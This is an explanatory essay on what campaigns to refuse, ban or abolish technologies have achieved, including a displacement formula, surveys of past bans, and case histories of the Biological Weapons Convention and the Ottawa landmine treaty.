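# What refusal and abolition campaigns against technologies achieved

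## Kinds of refusal and how to tell whether they worked

Refusal and abolition campaigns are organised attempts to stop people from building, selling or using a technology. The geographer Thomas Dekeyser, discussing the book *Techno-negative* (2026) on a University of Minnesota Press podcast, traced their history from machine breakers in ancient Greece to the far-left groups that bombed computer companies in France in the 1980s. The best-known refusers are the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines during the Industrial Revolution. Later campaigns have targeted biological weapons, landmines, nuclear weapons, nuclear power, genetically modified (GM) crops, gene editing, facial recognition, military AI and data centres. The newest target is frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Some campaigners oppose only superintelligence, AI that would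 exceed humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, though laws and campaigns define that word differently.

People who study technology disagree about whether refusal campaigns work. Some hold that a useful technology always comes back, while others point to a long list of technologies that nobody built. Part of the disagreement is about words, because "refusal" can mean a walkout, a six-month pause or a treaty, and these can fail in different ways.

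### The terms

Refusal, the broadest term, means declining to build, sell, buy, use or permit a technology, whether alone or as part of an organised campaign. When Amazon introduced AI-powered cameras to watch its drivers, some drivers put stickers over the lenses, as Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues recount in *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024).

A boycott is an organised refusal to buy from, work for or cooperate with a body until it changes what it does. Friends of the Earth ran one against products containing CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, says the boycott was particularly successful in Britain.

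A moratorium is a halt for a set time or until stated conditions are met. SPICE, a project on geoengineering (here, cooling the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere), was put on hold in September 2011 to allow more public deliberation, and ended in April 2012 without resuming.

A ban is a legal prohibition with no planned end. In July 2019, Oakland, California, barred its municipal departments from using facial recognition, becoming the third US city to do so according to *Bring on the Technology Bans* (Toyama, 2019). Shops in Oakland could still scan faces. This is an exception, meaning a use or user that a ban still permits. Exceptions are normal, and Keller and Appelman (2026) write in *An anatomy of digital technology bans* that bans on digital technologies "rarely amount to complete prohibitions".

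An abolition campaign seeks to end a technology altogether, including what already exists. The German movement against nuclear power was one, because it wanted to shut running reactors as well as stop new ones. Dekeyser uses "abolition" more broadly, to mean giving up a human-centred way of thinking about machines. The narrower sense is useful because an outsider can check whether abolition happened.

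### Four questions to put to a campaign

A campaign can change the law without achieving its stated aim, or win a law that changes nothing in practice, so it helps to ask about four things separately.

The deployment effect is the change in how much a technology is built or used, compared with what would have happened without the campaign. That comparison is the main difficulty, because a decline in use after a protest might have happened anyway, and a campaign may have slowed growth even if use kept rising.

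The governance effect is the change in laws, treaties, official rules or settled professional norms. Reversals are common enough to require a separate check of whether the change lasted. Malta, for example, stopped a video surveillance programme called Safe City, then years later appointed a new board to oversee it. Chappidi and Singh (2026) came across this case while collecting examples of abandoned AI systems for *To Build or Not to Build?*.

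Refused activity can move elsewhere. Displacement is the share of it that other people, firms or places take up. For example, Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but continued operating them in Pittsburgh.

A refusal cedes influence if the refuser loses a say in how a technology is built or used, and that say would have made a difference. In *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for the legal forum Verfassungsblog, the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas records the usual form of this worry about AI, which is that careful developers who hold back merely "yield the field" to less scrupulous ones. Refusers lose influence only if they had some power to begin with. An engineer who decides which safety tests a product must pass gives up far more by resigning than one whose managers ignore every objection.

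### The displacement calculation

Suppose a refuser supplies a share *s* of some activity and stops. If others take up a fraction *d* of what the refuser gave up, they add back *s* × *d*, and the activity as a whole falls by

*s* − *sd* = *s*(1 − *d*).

A company's size tells us little about what its refusal will achieve unless we also know how easily others can replace it. If a hypothetical company that makes 30% of the world's surveillance drones left the business and rivals took over 90% of its orders, they would replace 27 of the 30 percentage points, and the world would have 3% fewer drones. A company with 5% of the market would achieve the same reduction if rivals took over only 40% of its orders.

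A ban that binds everyone brings *s* close to 100%. It also leaves no lawful supplier to fill the gap, so *d* depends on exceptions and cheating. This is why arguments about weapons treaties are so often about verification, which is how outsiders can check whether the parties keep a ban.

The formula counts units of activity at a single moment, so its most obvious omission is delay. Rivals may eventually replace every drone but need two years to do it. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models what such time is worth. In the model, people learn about a dangerous technology both by developing it further and by waiting. Development is risky because nobody can undo it, while waiting delays benefits that people want soon. Restraint now preserves the option to stop later if what people learn in the meantime is bad. A delay is therefore worth much less if nobody learns anything during it, or if nobody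 would stop regardless of what they learned. The paper concludes that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal.

Cost and stigma are also missing. The replacement drones may be more expensive or worse, and some buyers will drop out later. Stigma can keep *d* low without any law. Harrison describes how protests made universities unwilling to run geoengineering experiments, even without a formal moratorium. Those who had stepped in by 2023 worked on a tiny scale by comparison. A start-up released less than 10 grams of sulphur per balloon flight, and an independent British researcher had under $1,000 of hardware. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty,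 relies on a similar effect among AI researchers, on the grounds that most of them want to obey the law and stay employed. That effect is a prediction, and it may be weaker because AI pays far better than geoengineering.

Refusal can also change the law, which then binds suppliers who took no part in the refusal. After the CFC boycott, the British aerosol industry dropped its opposition to regulation, which helped governments tighten the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, in 1990. Harrison is unsure how much credit the boycott deserves, since the chemical firm DuPont had by then seen that it could profit from selling substitutes.

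Some omitted factors count against refusal. If the company that quit was the one that vetted its customers, its rivals may sell to anybody, and the world could be more dangerous even with 3% fewer drones.

### Why causes are hard to establish

Campaigns often target technologies that are already failing. The Boeing 2707, a supersonic airliner, had received more than $1 billion from the US government when the Senate cut its funding in 1971. More than 30 environmental, labour and consumer groups had lobbied for the cut, but the aircraft also faced severe technical problems and rapidly rising costs, which Harrison thinks may have mattered more. Operation Plowshare, the US programme to use nuclear explosions for civilian purposes, is a clearer case. Harrison attributes its end mainly to rising costs, poor commercial prospects and a fading geopolitical rationale. Yet AI Impacts includes the use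 of nuclear explosions in construction, as a plausible case not yet investigated, in *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, its list of technologies that people may have given up out of concern for others despite a large incentive to pursue them.

Hindsight can instead make a successful campaign look unnecessary. A commenter on Harrison's essay *Efficacy of AI Activism* pointed out that once a protest succeeds, the technology it stopped comes to look "obviously doomed". Maas similarly complains that when states drop a weapon for moral reasons or out of fear of the risks, later observers assume it never could have worked. Researchers can therefore give a campaign too much or too little credit, and the surviving record may not be enough to tell which they have done.

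The choice of source matters as much. Chappidi and Singh gathered 91 cases of abandoned AI systems from a public database of AI incidents. Ethical concerns contributed to the decision in 81 of them, and a shortage of resources in 4. They also surveyed practitioners, who described 12 abandoned systems and 5 that they thought the organisation should have abandoned. Ethical concerns figured in 3 of these 17 cases and resources in 9. Neither set is a fair sample, because the database exists to record harms and so was bound to contain many ethical complaints, and the survey drew on only 28 practitioners. Still, anyone relying on newspaper reports alone would conclude that public outrage ends most AI projects, when many are abandoned without publicity because of bad data and small budgets. Johnson and colleagues based their study on public documents, and they suspect that some organisations in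 it had unstated reasons, such as pressure from shareholders.

Writers also pick the cases that suit them. *Can a technology really be stopped?* (If Anyone Builds It), written by advocates of halting AI, cites uranium enrichment, new drugs and the licensing of hairdressers. These cases show that governments regulate readily, but hairdressing remains widely available in the United States despite licensing. People can also draw different lessons from the same case. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control, but the plan failed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that some scholars treat it as a warning, while others say that such a radical proposal widened what people could imagine.

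### Three surveys that disagree

For *The Futility of Prohibition* (2006), Kevin Kelly, who writes the blog The Technium, looked for every large-scale prohibition of a technology in the last thousand years. He found about 40, counting only official bans by a nation, a religious group or a whole culture. A few lasted for centuries, including Ming China's ban on ships for exploration. Most lasted no longer than it normally took a technology of the period to become obsolete, and they became shorter as technology changed faster. Kelly concludes that prohibitions "are in effect postponements", and that a technology banned in one place will thrive in another.

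Kelly's evidence does not fully support the conclusion. The chart of how long prohibitions lasted includes only those that had ended, so it leaves out the most durable ones. This also helps produce the trend toward shorter bans, because a ban that began in 1990 could appear on a chart drawn in 2006 only if it had lasted 16 years or less, while one that began in 1700 could have lasted three centuries. Kelly also concedes that it is much harder to tell whether bans work while they are in force.

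Kelly later made the broader claim that no kind of technology has ever gone extinct worldwide. Maas's *Technically Lost* finds this hard to refute outright, but also finds that the practical ability to make something can fade within little more than a decade after a production line closes. The United States lost the know-how to make Fogbank, a secret material used in nuclear warheads, in the late 1980s and had to re-engineer it in the early 2000s. No campaign caused that loss, but it suggests that the effects of a ban that closes factories can outlast the ban itself.

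Maas's survey, *Paths Untaken*, starts from absent technologies, including nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological "death dust" weapons, a Soviet internet, and Edward Teller's design for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. States considered or started between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. In an online comment, Maas said the full list then had about 160 candidates, but warned that many needed much more work. Maas argues that people underestimate restraint because unbuilt weapons become historical footnotes.

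Maas makes a persuasive case that technologies often stall, but a much weaker one that refusal is the reason. The causes Maas lists include cost, bureaucratic infighting and a mistaken belief that Parliament had outlawed mechanised sawmills. Some of the explanations are also open to doubt. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to the view that petrol engines were more masculine, but batteries also could not compete on power. Surveys disagree even on basic facts. Kelly writes that Japan's prohibition of guns under the shoguns lasted a century, while Maas puts it at 250 years.

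Harrison tried to measure the contribution of protest, which Kelly and Maas leave out. Harrison uses "protest" broadly, to include public advocacy. Each figure below is the probability of the outcome with protest minus its probability without protest, in percentage points.

| Outcome | Points added by protest |
|---|---|
| Cancellation of SCoPEx, a Harvard geoengineering experiment | 30–60 |
| Europe's de facto moratorium on GM crops, late 1990s | 30–50 |
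| Germany's phase-out of nuclear power, 2011–2023 | 10–30 |
| National bans on CFCs, late 1970s | 5–25 |
| Kazakhstan giving up nuclear weapons, early 1990s | 5–15 |
| Sweden giving up its nuclear weapons programme, late 1960s | 1–15 |

If the European moratorium had a 40% chance without protest, for example, its chance with protest would be 70% to 90% under Harrison's range. In an earlier version of the essay, Harrison subtracted the chance without protest from 100%, which assumed that the protests had made each outcome certain. Harrison changed the definition after a reader pointed out that it overstated the protests' influence.

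The ranges are Harrison's own judgments, based on two to five hours of reading per case rather than a statistical sample, although Harrison calls them confidence intervals. Harrison acknowledges this and also discloses having taken part in AI protests. A larger limitation is that Harrison looked for technologies whose restraint protest might have influenced, so the table cannot be used to estimate how often protest fails.

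The three surveys count different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. Most formal bans may end, as Kelly says, while a great many technologies go unbuilt for other reasons. The main dispute is over how much a postponement is worth. Harrison grants that technologies with strong strategic advantages probably get built eventually, but asks whether "eventually" means a year, a decade or 300 years.

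None of the three compared successful campaigns with failed ones. Johnson and colleagues did, for a narrower class of technology. Of the 40 algorithms in their study that critics wanted withdrawn, organisations had abandoned 24 and were still using 16. They chose cases with plenty of public documentation, so the 60% abandoned can't be taken as the success rate of such campaigns in general. But because the study includes failures, readers can look for what the successful campaigns had that the others lacked.

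## Biological weapons

Biological weapons use disease-causing organisms, or the poisons that organisms make, against people, animals or crops. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans them. Refusal succeeded in one superpower, the United States, which gave up its arsenal before the treaty existed, but failed in the other, the Soviet Union, which signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its programme.

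### From the Geneva Protocol to an American arsenal

The first ban, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, prohibited the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. Governments could still build and stockpile them, and many reserved the right to retaliate in kind. By 1931 every major nation except the United States and Japan had ratified the protocol, according to *Matthew Meselson and the United States Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare*, a book chapter written in about 1973. Japan later used biological weapons in China.

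The United States started its biological weapons programme during the Second World War. Until 1956 the Army's field manual allowed biological warfare only in retaliation. The Army removed that restriction in the 1956 edition, which stated that no treaty in force bound the country. In 1959 generals from the Chemical Corps began giving speeches and placing magazine articles to win public support and money. Spending on chemical and biological weapons more than tripled under President Kennedy and reached $300 million a year by 1964. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, military officials seriously considered using a biological agent in an invasion of Cuba. The agent was meant to sicken rather than kill, but by one estimate it would have killed more than 1% of the people exposed.

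By the late 1960s the Army had seven agents in its stockpile. The programme had "finally reached fruition after 25 years of effort", according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology. It was succeeding, unlike some of the technologies that other campaigns have targeted.

### The scientists' campaign

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, learned about the programme in the summer of 1963 while working as a government consultant at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Officials there gave him secret documents, and the Army showed him around Fort Detrick, its biological research centre in Maryland. He decided that the weapons were undesirable on almost every count and wrote a critical report, which had little effect. He had included secret information to give the report authority, and later suspected that the secrecy had kept people from reading it.

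For the next few years Meselson worked mainly behind the scenes because he feared that publicity would interest other countries in the weapons. By 1966 the United States was using herbicides and tear gas on a large scale in Vietnam, and he concluded that American officials were already advertising these weapons to the world. He and John Edsall, a Harvard biochemist, started a petition calling for a White House review of policy, an end to the use of chemical weapons against people and crops in Vietnam, and a promise not to use chemical or biological weapons first. The organisers approached political moderates first, expecting more liberal scientists to follow.

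By February 1967, about 5,000 scientists, including 17 Nobel Prize winners, had signed a petition asking President Johnson to ban chemical and biological warfare, according to Kramer's *Over 5000 Scientists Ask President To Ban Chemical-Biological Warfare* in the Harvard student newspaper. Hornig, Johnson's science adviser, passed the petition on to him the same day. In *Scientists' Petition on Chemical and Biological Weapons* (1967), Hornig told Johnson that the group was not just attacking the Vietnam War in disguise, and recommended announcing a policy of no first use, with exceptions for riot gases and herbicides. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, had earlier agreed with such a statement but did not want to push it against the objections of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. Johnson never acted on the recommendation.

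A nerve gas accident and the Army's response to it then helped the campaign more than the petition had. In March 1968 nerve gas drifted away from a test site in Utah, and more than 6,000 sheep died. The Army at first denied that it had run any tests and took fourteen months to admit everything that had happened. A book by the journalist Seymour Hersh that spring caused another uproar, and by February 1969 two national television networks had shown documentaries on the subject. That summer the Senate Armed Services Committee decided to cut all money for developing offensive chemical and biological weapons from the next budget.

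Some scientists also asked colleagues to stop doing the work. In February 1968, 428 French and Japanese academics urged Americans to end research on such weapons for Vietnam, as NZPA-Reuter's *American Research* reported. Later that year, in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Founding Document* (1968), MIT faculty members declared that they opposed developing them and would ask students to think carefully before helping to build destructive weapons. These appeals added to the publicity, but there is little sign that the Army ran short of willing researchers.

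### Why Nixon gave the weapons up

Richard Nixon became president in January 1969 and had no part in the expansion of the 1960s, so he could reverse it without admitting a mistake. His Secretary of Defense, Melvin Laird, requested a review in a memo of 30 April because he expected criticism to grow, as Wampler (2001) shows from declassified papers in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*. The American ambassador to the United Nations also warned of "considerable difficulties" there if the government did not settle its position, in a letter listed in the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*.

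The clearest record of the arguments is a top-secret summary that the National Security Council staff wrote in October 1969. The staff thought lethal biological weapons had no clearly defined military use. The weapons were a poor choice for battle because their effects were hard to predict or confine and victims would take time to fall ill. They were also a poor choice for retaliation, because the United States might not detect an attack quickly or know who had made it. In an all-out nuclear war they would probably be redundant. The staff could see an advantage for non-lethal biological weapons only against a poorly defended enemy that could not escalate. No agency wanted to keep an offensive capability except possibly the Joint Chiefs.

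Meselson also argued that a country with a huge nuclear arsenal had no need for biological weapons and would only help smaller states and terrorists by developing them, because the weapons were cheap and suited to surprise attacks on large populations. Wampler confirms that Meselson gave studies to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser and a former Harvard colleague. It is harder to show that this argument swayed the government. The October summary mentions that the weapons were inexpensive and that almost any industrial nation could make them, but it does not list their spread among the reasons for giving them up.

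On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced all use of biological weapons and limited research to defence. Officials then drew up plans to destroy the stocks. The weapons' low military value explains much of this decision but not its timing, because Meselson had made a similar case in 1963 and spending had kept rising. By 1969 Congress was threatening the budget. The protests had helped to make a full biological arsenal politically damaging, and the council's staff judged that damage "unacceptable".

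The campaign attacked chemical weapons at the same time as biological ones, and the worst scandals involved chemicals. Nerve gas killed the sheep, and American forces were using herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam. Yet Nixon renounced only the first use of lethal and incapacitating chemicals and kept a stockpile for retaliation, which the Defense Department wanted. If protest had been the main reason he gave up biological weapons, he should have given up chemical weapons first. Most likely, protest forced the government to review both programmes, and military value largely decided which one survived.

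Toxins, the poisons that organisms make, fell between the two categories. Nixon could keep them, keep only those that chemists could make synthetically, or give them up. In February 1970 he gave them up, which according to the 1973 chapter went further than any of his government advisers had recommended. Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview with Meselson, credits Meselson alone with this decision. He may deserve that credit for the final choice, but Wampler's documents show that the Joint Chiefs thought only one of the toxins worth further research, so Nixon was again giving up something the military did not value highly.

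Meselson kept his ties to the government, and his influence there, while opposing its policy on biological weapons. He helped organise the public campaign but also continued to advise the arms control agency, briefed senators in private and sent papers to Kissinger. He had unusual advantages, though, including having once been Kissinger's neighbour.

### What the treaty forbids and permits

Britain had proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1969, instead of waiting for one that also covered chemical weapons. Nixon's decision allowed the United States to support it, and the Soviet Union dropped its objections to a separate treaty in 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. It now binds 189 states (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*).

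Members of the Biological Weapons Convention may not develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins in types or quantities that peaceful purposes do not justify. They also may not build equipment to deliver them as weapons, or help anyone else do any of these things. They had to destroy their existing weapons or convert them to peaceful use. The text does not explicitly forbid use, because the Geneva Protocol already did, but members have since agreed that the convention covers use as well.

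The treaty bans a purpose rather than a list of organisms, so it also covers agents discovered after 1972. Medical research and work on defences remain legal, and the exception for defences is the most important one. The drawback of banning a purpose is that finding a dangerous organism in a laboratory does not prove a violation, because an inspector would also have to establish why it was there.

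This helps explain why the treaty has no verification system, but politics also mattered. The Soviet Union opposed inspections on its territory, and Western governments were willing to proceed without them because they reasoned that a state would gain little by cheating if the weapons were of little use. A state that suspects a violation can consult the other parties or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Three of the five, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, were the treaty's official custodians.

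### Biopreparat and Sverdlovsk

The Soviet Union broke the treaty almost from the start. In 1973 and 1974, while Western biologists were pausing some of their experiments with recombinant DNA, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, an organisation that did weapons research under the cover of civilian vaccine and drug production. Ken Alibek (formerly Kanatjan Alibekov), a former deputy head of Biopreparat, has estimated that it employed over 30,000 people by the late 1980s and that about as many worked elsewhere in the Soviet programme. These are one insider's estimates and could be far off, but historians agree that it was the largest biological weapons programme ever built.

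In April and May 1979, people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals, died of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American agencies suspected a leak from a military laboratory in the city but could not inspect it.

Meselson led a team to the city in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed. They interviewed victims' relatives and local doctors, visited cemeteries and studied autopsy specimens. Officials had confiscated many records, but some survived. The team then worked out where the victims had lived and worked. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) found that most of them had been in a narrow zone running south from the military site to the edge of the city. Livestock had died further along the same line, and the line matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak. Bad meat would not normally cause deaths in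 a line that followed the wind. The team concluded that the bacteria had escaped from the military site through the air. Nearly 70 people died, according to Infection Control Today, a trade magazine.

The pattern of deaths shows where the anthrax came from, but not why the laboratory had it. Russian generals said that the site had been developing a vaccine, and continued to doubt that it was the source. Alibek told the American documentary series Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace an exhaust filter, and that hundreds of thousands could have died if the wind had been blowing towards the city, though that figure is speculation. More importantly, President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the Soviet Union had continued its offensive programme after signing the treaty, said that the military had caused the outbreak, and ordered the programme closed.

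The treaty's procedures did little to expose any of this. Foreign governments learned about the scale of Biopreparat mainly from defectors, beginning with the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989. Russia agreed in September 1992 to let American and British teams visit its facilities, but it kept the teams out of military sites, and the arrangement lapsed within a few years.

### Were the weapons simply unattractive?

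Nixon's papers support, for the United States, the claim sceptics of disarmament often make that states give up only the weapons they do not want. The Soviet case is a problem for this theory. Like the United States, the Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons, and its biological weapons had the same unpredictable effects and delays, yet its leaders funded them for two decades. A weapon's appeal evidently depends on who is judging it and what they hope to do with it.

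The Soviet leadership may have judged differently for several reasons. Soviet planners were more interested in using the weapons as part of an all-out war, a possibility that the American staff had called "credible but tenuous". Ambitious biologists told the leadership that new genetic methods could make better weapons, and weapons money helped rebuild Soviet biology, which Stalin's government had badly damaged. Wampler also thinks the Soviets suspected that the Americans had never stopped. The main American programme had stopped, but a Senate investigation found in 1975 that the CIA had kept a small stock of agents and toxins against Nixon's orders.

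The treaty may even have made cheating more valuable, since a state that kept its weapons would face rivals who had given theirs up. But that advantage was limited in practice. A secret arsenal cannot deter anyone who does not know about it, and there is no good evidence that the Soviet Union used biological weapons in war after signing.

American scientists could attack their country's programme in public, while Soviet scientists could not. Congress could also cut the programme's funding, and newspapers could embarrass the Army. Two countries are too few to prove that this openness explains the different outcomes, and they differed in many other ways, but the comparison makes it harder to dismiss the protests as unimportant. The weapons' low military value made them easy for Nixon to give up once somebody had forced him to decide whether to keep them. Nobody outside the Soviet state could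 force its leaders to make that decision.

### What the ban changed

The United States destroyed its biological arsenal, and no government now openly claims to have biological weapons. But the Soviet Union's Biopreparat grew so large that worldwide work on these weapons may well have increased between 1972 and the late 1980s. The Soviet programme began long before Nixon ended the American one, and nobody has shown that it would have stayed small if he had not, so this growth was not displacement in the usual sense. The US State Department still accuses Russia of running an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

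The change in norms is easier to see. In 1959 American generals were promoting biological weapons in popular magazines. Twenty years later the Soviet government would not admit to having any. The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab* recounts that for a decade officials blamed an anthrax outbreak on diseased meat or natural causes. The stigma did not stop the Soviet programme, but it forced the government to hide the programme, which made it harder to threaten anyone with the weapons.

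The treaty also gives states a legal basis for demanding answers. Without the treaty, Biopreparat would have been alarming but largely legal, since the Geneva Protocol did not ban possession. States with weak accusations can also use this legal basis. In 2022 Russia became the first country to use the treaty's complaint procedure at the Security Council, accusing the United States and Ukraine of running military biological laboratories. Only Russia and China voted for Russia's proposed investigation.

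Defensive research has continued to cause trouble. Nixon's policy allowed some work on offensive methods where it was necessary for developing defences, and outsiders cannot easily tell such work from preparation for attack. The research also poses a more direct danger. In 2001 somebody posted anthrax to American journalists and politicians, and five people died. The FBI later blamed a scientist at the Army's defensive laboratory, who died before any trial. A National Academy of Sciences panel found that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to establish where the anthrax came from.

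### The failed protocol and the talks since

After the Soviet revelations, the treaty's members tried to add the verification it lacked. From 1995 they negotiated a protocol that would have required states to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, accept visits to them, and allow investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001 the George W. Bush administration rejected the draft. According to Wampler, it objected that the protocol could not reliably verify compliance and might expose defensive research and companies' trade secrets. The talks collapsed, and a review conference that December broke up after the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate.

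The American doubts about verification had some merit. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors in Iraq had far stronger powers than the protocol would have granted, and it still took them until 1995 to get Iraq to admit to an offensive biological programme. A small programme might have escaped the protocol's visits. But the administration was comparing the protocol with reliable verification, when the practical alternative was no verification. The worst known violation had involved tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites, and routine visits would have made a programme of that size harder and more expensive to conceal.

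The members did not return to the subject in earnest until 2022, when they set up a working group on strengthening the treaty. They hoped it would finish by the end of 2025, but it did not. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the treaty with an AI verification system, but he did not explain how it would work. AI may help sift trade records or satellite images, but it would not by itself give anyone access to a closed military laboratory.

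By August 2026 the group had held nine sessions. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), by two staff members of a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes progress on a proposed body to review new science, including how often it would report. States still disagreed about trade. Some wanted easier access to materials and technology for peaceful purposes, while others wanted to keep their right to block exports that might contribute to weapons. The group is supposed to make recommendations in seven areas, including compliance and verification, before a review conference in 2027, and it had five negotiating days left after August.

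Meanwhile the range of possible threats is widening. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026) argues that new measures must also cover AI-enabled risks and attacks on agriculture and materials. UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a similar appeal when the group met again on 7 December 2026. He credited the treaty with helping to prevent catastrophe for more than 50 years but warned that AI is making the means of developing these weapons easier to obtain, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). The treaty still had no permanent scientific body and no way to verify compliance. Its members decide by consensus, so a single government can block efforts to add either.

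## Landmines and nuclear weapons

Campaigners against landmines and nuclear weapons helped friendly governments write total bans that the strongest military powers would not sign. Both superpowers had joined the earlier Biological Weapons Convention, although the Soviet Union violated it. The 1997 landmine treaty led its members to destroy tens of millions of mines, but five European states have now left it. The 2017 nuclear treaty has 75 members, none of which has nuclear weapons. Earlier campaigns against nuclear weapons, over fallout in the 1950s and the arms race in the 1980s, had asked for less and directed their demands at the governments that had the weapons.

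### How the landmine campaign got its treaty

An antipersonnel mine explodes when a person steps on it or comes near, and it can stay dangerous for decades after a war. In October 1992 six organisations, including Human Rights Watch and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation, founded a joint campaign for a complete ban. They had seen what mines did in the countries where they worked, according to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025).

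Governments were already discussing mines under a UN convention on conventional weapons. Those talks required consensus, so any state that relied on mines could block a ban, and in 1996 they produced only modest new limits. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) describes how Canada got around the consensus rule. In October 1996 it hosted 50 states and 24 observers at a conference in Ottawa. At the end, Lloyd Axworthy, the Canadian foreign minister, invited governments to return in fourteen months to sign a finished treaty.

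The new talks were for governments that already wanted a ban. In the final round, held in Oslo in September 1997, a two-thirds majority could settle disputes. The United States would join only if it could keep its mines in Korea, exempt mines it packed together with anti-tank mines, and have nine years before the main duties applied. The other delegations refused, and the Americans withdrew. That December, 122 countries signed the Ottawa Convention.

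Members of the Mine Ban Treaty promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear the mines from their land. They may keep some mines for training, and the ban does not cover anti-vehicle mines or mines that a soldier sets off by hand.

The landmine treaty has no permanent inspectors. Governments report on their own compliance, and since 1998 the campaign's researchers have checked those reports against public information. This is weak verification, but it works better for landmines than it would for biological weapons, because mines tend to injure people once armies lay them, and hospitals and journalists notice the injuries.

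The campaign lost little influence by leaving the consensus forum. The major powers would not have accepted a ban there, and the forum's weaker rules on mines still bind the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan.

### Stockpiles, production, trade and casualties

| | Around the treaty's start | Latest count |
|---|---|---|
| Countries that make antipersonnel mines or have not ruled it out | about 50 | 12 (2025) |
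| Countries and areas with mined land | 99 (1999) | at least 65, including suspected cases (2026) |
| Recorded deaths and injuries in a year | about 9,000 (1999) | 6,929 (2025) |

The treaty's clearest effect is on stockpiles. By 2025, 94 members had destroyed more than 55 million mines, according to the campaign's yearly survey, Landmine Monitor (2025). Armies would have scrapped some of these mines anyway as the mines aged, but would probably have replaced many of them. Greece missed its deadline for destroying its stockpile in 2008 and Ukraine did in 2010, and both still had stocks.

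Legal trade in landmines had almost disappeared by the late 1990s. The treaty was not the only cause, since the United States had already suspended its exports in 1992. No producer outside the treaty took over the export market. The biggest exception came in November and December 2024, when the United States announced two transfers of mines to Ukraine, apparently reversing its moratorium.

Casualties are harder to interpret. The campaign's researchers recorded about 3,500 in 2013, the lowest figure since they began counting, but the number then rose with the wars in Syria, Yemen, Ukraine and Myanmar. The 2025 total was 10% higher than in 2024, according to *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) by the clearance charity MAG. That total includes casualties from unexploded shells and bombs, which the treaty does not cover. Improvised mines, often the work of armed groups that cannot join a treaty,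 caused more casualties in 2024 than any other type. Factory-made antipersonnel mines still caused 1,540, three times as many as in 2020.

About half of the landmine casualties in 2025 occurred in two countries that never joined the ban. Myanmar had 1,891 and Syria 1,602, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). This is consistent with the ban protecting people where governments accept it, but both countries have also had long civil wars, which would have raised casualties even if they had joined.

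Global Rift overstates the restraint of the major holdouts when it writes that for years even they largely avoided using antipersonnel mines. The United States did largely avoid them, with only one known use since the 1991 Gulf War. But Russia used them in Chechnya, India and Pakistan laid huge numbers along their border in 2001 and 2002, and Myanmar's army has used them every year since monitoring began.

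Clearance has also been slower than the treaty's members planned. In 2014 they set a goal of finishing everywhere by 2025, but 32 countries still had clearance deadlines that year, and 26 of them had been at work for two decades or more. Thirty-two members have cleared every known minefield, most recently Croatia in March 2026. The campaign's 2025 survey counted at least 57 countries and areas with mined land. The 2026 survey put the number at 65 or more, according to MAG, though that figure includes places where mines are only suspected.

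### The withdrawals since 2025

No country had left the Ottawa Convention until Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania completed their withdrawals in December 2025. Finland followed in January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

All five cited Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and the danger they now saw to themselves, as their reason. Russia never joined the treaty and has used antipersonnel mines extensively in Ukraine, so a member at war with Russia would be giving up a weapon its enemy had. Mines are cheap, and they help a small army slow an attack along a border too long to guard. The five states had joined when Russia looked less threatening. Lithuania ratified the treaty in 2003, Estonia acceded in 2004 and Latvia in 2005, and Finland and Poland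 joined from 2012 (Delval and Rogers, *Legality and Reality*, 2025).

Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) objects that the withdrawals put civilians at risk unnecessarily. Opponents of withdrawal argue that anti-vehicle mines remain legal, as do drones and artillery, which do much of the killing in Ukraine. They also argue that any minefields would be on the defenders' own land, where their citizens would have to live with them. Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in the treaty, but that border is short and far from most Norwegians, so Norway's choice does not prove that Finland or Estonia could safely have done the same.

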